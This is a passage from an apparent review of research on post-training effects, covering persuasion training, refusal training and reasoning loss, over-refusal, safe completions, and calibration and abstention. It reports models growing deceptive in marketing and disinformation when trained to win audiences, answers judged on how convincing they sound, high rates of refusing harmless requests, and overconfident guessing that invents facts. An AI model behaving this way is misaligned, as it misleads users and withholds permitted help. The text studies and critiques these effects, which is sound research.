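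Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounts for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose task descriptions were cut short in about 30% of cases.

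The original evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but the story experiments are poor evidence about RLHF in general. They show what happens when a reward depends on how convincing an answer sounds and contains no information about whether it is true. The simulated booking customers similarly couldn't see that the tool had failed. With the full stories, giving correct answers became a practical way to earn the reward, and approval and accuracy improved together.

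### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win customers, votes and likes. They report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both fine-tuned with LoRA. Each wrote pairs of messages about a product, a political candidate or a news story, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters who each chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most characters preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' comments on both messages.

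The reported gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model. A 6.3% increase in sales therefore means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative to low starting rates, and in two of the three settings the paired figures come from different training runs:

| Setting | Win rate | Problem messages before and after training |
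|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 2.28% to 2.60% (Llama, text feedback) |
| Elections | 54.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 5.70% to 6.97% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) |
| Social media | 57.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% (Qwen, text feedback) |

The increase in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in a test set of 1,024 products. It could easily be noise, because three checks of the untrained Llama model gave rates between 1.76% and 2.54%. The increase in social-media disinformation is larger, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. But the check counted any number that wasn't in the source material as disinformation, so it would flag a true statistic as well as an invented death toll.

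On social media, however, Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback while it won 52.4% of contests, so more engagement didn't always require more disinformation. The study had no matched control, such as a model trained on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of the change in either direction.

The simulated audience is another weakness. Its characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and unlike real customers, they could not look up a product or return it if the description was false. When El and Zou replaced the characters with basic demographic profiles, populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation no longer did.

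The sales gains carried over to people. When 38 participants compared pairs of product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers. The participants weren't asked to check the descriptions, so it's unclear whether false claims helped persuade them. Most of the winning descriptions were probably accurate, since the check flagged only 2.60% of that model's pitches.

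## Refusal training and reasoning ability

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. In 2025, researchers found that this training could also make a model much worse at mathematics and science. Researchers later avoided most of that loss by restricting how the weights could change or by rewording the refusals. Refusals of harmless requests have proved harder to prevent.

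### Harmful answers, needless refusals and correct solutions

The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Tests for it mostly use requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen program. Reasoning accuracy is the share of mathematics, science or programming problems that the model solves.

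A low harmful-answer rate means little by itself. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* notes that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have a harmful-answer rate of 0%, but an over-refusal rate of 100% and a reasoning accuracy of 0%. Milder cases are harder to spot. If a model starts refusing a fifth of math problems, its reasoning accuracy falls even if it could still solve them.

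A low refusal rate can mislead too, because it may mean that the model also complies with harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology research prompts, includes a separate set of 15 requests that a safe model should refuse. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" to count refusals would miss replies that look helpful but withhold the main information. Human raters for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had to count such replies as refusals.

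### The safety tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of the problem in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers started with s1.1-32B, which others had made by fine-tuning an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, in five passes through the data.

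The team compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the same short thought comes before every refusal. In the other set, a sample from a collection called SafeChain, a DeepSeek-R1 model had written long reasoning about each request. To measure harm, the team asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a classifier judge the answers. The table gives all scores as percentages:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
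|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Or reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised average accuracy by 22.6 points but more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Further training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than before reasoning training. Training on refusals that included reasoning instead preserved about two-thirds of the accuracy gain and halved the harmful-answer rate, though that rate was still nearly twice the ordinary model's.

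Some of these differences amount to only a few questions. The fall from 40% to 30% on AIME, for example, is three questions. But the damage from short refusals is far too large to be noise, since the model got 214 more questions wrong on MATH-500 alone.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only two datasets and one training method, which is weak evidence that it is unavoidable. The experiment also lacked a matched control. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning and ordinary answers would have shown how much of the damage came from learning to refuse and how much from learning to skip reasoning steps.

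### Why short refusals may stop a model from thinking

The DirectRefusal dataset follows every harmful question with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*). Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce this thought after harmful questions. Because the dataset contains no harmless questions with a different response, the same weight changes can make the thought more likely after any question. A model that starts its reply to an algebra problem with this thought will skip the working and probably the answer.

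Consistent with this explanation, Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that models fully fine-tuned on these refusals often refused programming tasks. A common coding test had hidden the problem by starting every reply with a sentence that introduces a program, so the researchers removed that sentence.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary chat models. After full fine-tuning on refusals alone, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The team read the replies and found that such models often refused harmless requests, so much of the apparent loss of knowledge was probably a failure to answer.

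*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing reasoning more directly, by removing the reasoning from a set of refusals but leaving it in the answers to harmless questions. Average reasoning accuracy for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters fell to 64.1%, compared with 67.6% when the refusals included reasoning. The loss is much smaller than the 31 points in the safety tax experiment, perhaps because the harmless examples still included reasoning, or because the team used LoRA.

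Missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since s1.1-32B also lost 7 points after training on SafeChain's long, reasoned refusals. Huang and colleagues suggested that a model might lose less if the refusals resembled its own writing. They had a partial test of this, because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning and one of their three reasoning models was also from DeepSeek:

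| Model | GPQA before and after SafeChain | Harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 to 51.52 | 60.4 to 30.8 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 to 41.41 | 29.5 to 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 to 54.55 | 50.7 to 42.1 |

With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point of accuracy, or two questions out of 198, compared with 15 points with DirectRefusal. But SafeChain also reduced its harmful answers by less than 9 points, so the model may have lost little accuracy because it learned little from the training. LIMO-32B is evidence against this as a general rule, since it lost 8 points of accuracy without becoming any safer.

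### Refusal training with LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the short refusals but changed the training method, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that break usage policies, and on BeaverTails, the source of the harmful questions in the safety tax experiment. They tested reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model answered every reasoning question eight times, which reduces the effect of chance.

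Full fine-tuning again made the models safer but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their accuracy close to its original level, even at rank 1, the smallest possible setting. For the 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in the earlier example, rank 1 means adjusting 24,576 numbers instead of 151 million. In the 14-billion-parameter model, changing only 16 of the 48 layers, those near the middle, worked nearly as well as changing all of them.

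The 14-billion-parameter model still did slightly worse than before on AIME and on the stricter versions of both programming tests, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests.

The experiment shows that refusal training doesn't have to destroy reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that LoRA is generally better than full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same learning rate, and the earlier GPT-2 experiments showed that this kind of comparison can make LoRA look better than it is. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might also have preserved more accuracy.

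Other researchers have had less success with the same refusals. When Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on DirectRefusal with a different LoRA set-up, its average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.9%, and it refused half of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. Qwen3-8B became slightly more accurate after the same training, but its over-refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 37.6%, an increase that tests of only reasoning and harmful answers would not have shown.

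LoRA also failed when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary model whose instruction-following ability they wanted to preserve. No checkpoint had a good combination of safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. This fits their theory that LoRA works best when the ability to be preserved is complex and the new behaviour is simple.

However, Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on larger models of the same general kind. They trained only on refusals of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training:

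| Llama-3.1-8B | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |

LoRA worked almost as well on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered Mistral-7B's chat score by about 5% and its MMLU score by about 6%. Differences in model size, refusal data or tests may explain the conflicting results, so the exception for instruction following may not apply to every ordinary model.

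### Refusals in the model's own words

Two teams followed up on the idea that unfamiliar writing causes the damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the model they were about to train to rewrite each refusal and its reasoning in its own words. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on the resulting data.

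Before this training, s1.1-7B had an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the results with three sets of refusals, before and after rewriting:

| Refusals | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
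| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the text reduced the loss of reasoning accuracy in every case and lowered safety only slightly, though the models still lost between 9 and 16 points of accuracy. The larger s1.1-32B's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal text, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten text. Its resistance to one set of jailbreaks was 91.6% with the original text and 82.0% with the rewritten text.

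The team also varied the share of rewritten examples in a fixed set of 600. As the share rose from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This is good evidence that something about the original text lowered accuracy, but unfamiliar style is only one possible cause. Rewriting also replaces a single repeated thought with many different ones. The gain was smallest for STAR-1, which already had detailed reasoning, so much of the benefit may come from removing the repetition.

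The best result came from combining rewriting with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights less precisely to save memory. The model averaged 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety, both higher than the starting model. Training with QLoRA on the original text left the safety scores unchanged, which suggests that the model learned very little from the refusals at the low learning rate the team used.

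Lee and colleagues had each model write its refusals from scratch. They put an instruction before each harmful request telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They recorded its reasoning and refusal, removed any reply that a safety classifier rejected, and trained the model to give the same replies without the instruction. The model also wrote its own answers to harmless requests, without any such instruction. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, all trained with LoRA:

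| Refusals | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.05 | 0.4 | 76.08 |
| DirectRefusal | 24.42 | 37.6 | 77.98 |
| SafeChain | 41.20 | 1.2 | 78.68 |
| Written by the model itself | 9.14 | 1.2 | 78.42 |

After training on its own refusals, the model gave about a quarter as many harmful answers as before and became slightly more accurate. Over-refusal rose by the equivalent of two prompts in 250. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on STAR-1 produced fewer harmful answers than training on the model's own refusals (21.3% compared with 27.1%) but lower reasoning accuracy (64.5% compared with 67.6%).

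In the most informative test, Qwen3-1.7B lost about half a percentage point of reasoning accuracy after training on its own replies, but 22.6 points after training on replies that a DeepSeek model of similar size had written by the same procedure. The DeepSeek model's weaker reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the loss, because Qwen's average fell from 64.9% to about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8%.

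### Over-refusal

Models learn to over-refuse from very few examples. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on just ten examples from DirectRefusal. Its share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered fell from 100% to 51.8%. Training on all 1,000 examples hardly changed the share of harmless requests answered. With R1-ACT, the model answered 81.2% of the harmless requests after training on the full set and 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples. The full set includes harmless requests with reasoning about why they are harmless, which probably explains much of the difference.

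A method can preserve reasoning accuracy and still cause many needless refusals. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful requests and reasoning problems, and adjusted the safety updates so that they interfered less with reasoning. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The small change in the average largely obscures a 6-point drop in one programming score.

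The model's over-refusal rate, averaged over three tests, rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. When the team added harmless requests to the training mixture, the rate rose only to 22.3%. Adding them also made the model slightly less safe, lowering its average score on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1.

Current commercial models rarely refuse the easier harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models tested refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts from FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. A low XSTest score is therefore weak evidence that a developer has solved the problem of models refusing harmless requests, including for models trained on their own refusals.

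Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the model's training. On another difficult set of prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5 before the model could finish a reply, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Retraining the model would not remove the classifier's refusals, which made up almost three-quarters of the total.

People may also disagree about which requests should be refused. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 configurations of language models to help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. Most replies discussed the reasons for doubting the rule, so the models must have refused many requests despite having identified those reasons. Whether each refusal counts as over-refusal depends on a moral judgement about when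 it is right to break a rule.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusal training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its earlier training taught models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a firework from a distance. The user could be preparing a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions when the question sounded technical, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound more suspicious.

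The new training judges the answer instead. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. Here are three possible answers to the firework question, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
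|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice and where to find the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the scores prevents high helpfulness from making up for a complete lack of safety. With a plain average, an answer that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would still get 0.5.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers judged both models' answers to a sample of 2,000 real prompts about illegal or harmful activities. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They preferred the safe-completion model's answer for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking had a similar advantage over o3, with 90%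 of answers rated safe compared with 85%, but those models also differ in many other ways.

The unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On biology prompts where an answer could help someone cause serious harm, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the controlled comparison, automatic grading found slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

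The controlled pair is good evidence that the new reward improved helpfulness without making the model less safe overall. OpenAI had relaxed its policy on such requests, but the reviewers never saw the policy, so their ratings didn't depend on it. Part of the helpfulness gain comes from more useful refusals, such as those that suggest an alternative, so a user with a legitimate purpose may still not get the details they need. The comparison didn't cover reasoning accuracy.

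### How far the conflict goes

Several teams have found that some kinds of refusal training reduce reasoning accuracy in different models, so the effect is well established. The evidence suggests that particular refusal data and training methods cause the loss more than safety itself does. Changing the source of the replies altered the loss by more than 20 points, and LIMO-32B lost accuracy without becoming safer. The claim that safety and reasoning are incompatible fails on the tests used so far, since Qwen3-8B became both much safer and slightly more accurate when trained on its own refusals.

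The conflict between preventing harm and helping with harmless requests is harder to remove. If a display technician and a bomb-maker send the same question about fireworks, and the model has nothing else to tell them apart, it can't give the wiring details to the technician and withhold them from the bomb-maker. Safe completions let it offer both of them something useful, but it would need more information about the users to give only the technician the full answer.

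## Rewards for correct answers, calibration and admitting ignorance

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess, answer and state its uncertainty, or decline to answer. If training rewards only correct answers, guessing is never worse than declining and usually better. Models trained this way tend to solve more problems, but they also try to answer more questions that have no answer and are often far too confident. New rewards can correct much of this overconfidence, though researchers disagree about whether these rewards reduce accuracy.

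### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, and a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help a user find its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

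*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence. A model asked for the capital of Australia might assign a probability of 0.6 to the token "Canberra", write that it is 95% sure, or decline to answer. These signs can conflict, and users normally see only the text.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

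ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be right.

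The Brier score avoids this weakness by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a model states for its answer being correct and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 95% gives 0.2725. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected score. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.7 whatever probability the model states.

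### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent facts partly because tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average and declining is worth nothing. Guessing pays at any chance above zero. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues give a general rule for making answers worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t:

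penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer (the paper misprints this as 2), and a threshold of 90% requires 9. The paper proposes stating the threshold in each question's instructions so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and a set of difficult MATH problems, gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks checkpoints by these scores will therefore favour models that guess. The usual RLVR reward creates the same incentive to guess during training.

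This argument explains why a model would answer when it should decline, but it doesn't fully explain why the model would claim to be 95% sure, because a reward for correctness doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

### How post-training changes calibration

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead raise the probability of answers that score well, even if the model's probabilities stop matching how often it is right.

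In an early example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's plots of confidence against accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see where in training calibration worsens. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

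Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such results in any of them.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, supplied figures for six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU questions and measured confidence by the probability of each answer option. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. These are averages over the six models:

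| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training accounts for most of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE), but the size of the rise varied widely between models. With the chat template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model. The comparison covers each company's whole post-training process, so it can't show which stage caused the rise.

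The same team found that models overrate answers presented as their own. The team showed each post-trained model a question with one of its four options, right or wrong, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. Confidence in the model's "own" answers was 18 percentage points higher on average when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The weights and the answers were identical, so the framing must have caused the difference. Sycophancy would have made the models more confident in the user's suggestions instead. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method, without retraining.

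### Overconfidence during RLVR

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

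RLVR lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) across five mathematics tests from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. This improvement hid an increase in overconfidence in the model's token probabilities. When the team counted only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. When the model stated its confidence in words, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, though its stated confidence remained much too high.

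Further SFT can repair calibration after reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data, using a different method for each. The data covered seven tasks, including news classification, school arithmetic and trivia. For classification, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

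| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's summary, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell after both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can improve calibration on tasks in its training data. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning had damaged the model, because the team had no version of the model from before that stage.

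As with refusals, the source of the examples mattered. SFT on the original GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

Better calibration also helped the model decide when to look up documents. The team let it do so for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased lookups from 25% to 31% of questions, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain available from looking up all of them.

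### Declining questions that have no answer

Some questions can't have a definite answer. If a dog's prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and mathematics problems with key facts removed. It measures how often a model abstains on them, whether by saying it doesn't know, pointing out the missing information or expressing uncertainty. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

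AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had targeted, and often invented facts missing from the question. Letting s1.1-32B reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't improve abstention, and on one dataset made it worse.

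Developers made both of these reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, not by rewarding correct answers. Training on solutions that nearly always end in a definite answer can teach a model to produce one. The published checkpoints of Tulu 3 provide a more direct test of RLVR. SFT and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context, and RLVR then reduced abstention. Without a matched control, this shows that the loss occurred during RLVR but not what caused it.

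Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. The other models also gave that reply less often after training.

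Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with altered versions that had no answer, and to reward only "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture:

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% to 81% | 90% to 88% | 55% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% to 85% | 90% to 85% | 57% to 50% |
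| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% to 4% | 80% to 80% | 57% to 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% to 79% | 83% to 79% | 15% to 12% |

Three of the models learned to decline unanswerable questions, but they lost a few points on school arithmetic and up to 8 points on competition problems. The smallest model barely learned to do so and lost 10 points on AMC 2023, though figures for that test are less certain because it has only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

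Faulty data may have caused some of this degradation. A language model had altered the problems to make them unanswerable, but two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of the alterations had not produced a good unanswerable problem. Any problems that still had answers would have trained the models to decline questions they could solve.

The mixture also rewards "I don't know" only when a question has no answer, so it doesn't reward admitting ignorance in general. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the guess is more likely to be right than the question is to be unanswerable. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem that clearly has an answer should therefore still guess. The trained models declined up to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, a kind absent from their training. But every answerable test question was in mathematics, so the models may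 have been declining factual questions in general.

Reasoning models sometimes recognise that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found cases where models expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models could detect unanswerable questions internally, and that a two-stage method made them abstain more without harming their reasoning. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped on AbstentionBench. These results suggest that part of the loss is a change in default behaviour.

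The problem persists in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they handled unanswerable questions worse than their non-reasoning versions did. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning about these questions as about answerable ones. The paper also reports that rewarding efficient reasoning during training made them better at abstaining.

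### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For an answer that is right with probability p, the best q is p itself, which gives an expected reward of p². An honest 70% therefore earns 0.49, while claiming 95% for the same answer earns 0.4275. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

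The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it has no upper limit, so it can favor this strategy even when combined with the correctness term. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success would earn about −0.30 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence.

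The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. It trained other copies on mathematics, and tested all of them on other subjects as well:

| Trained on, tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
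| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same subject | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

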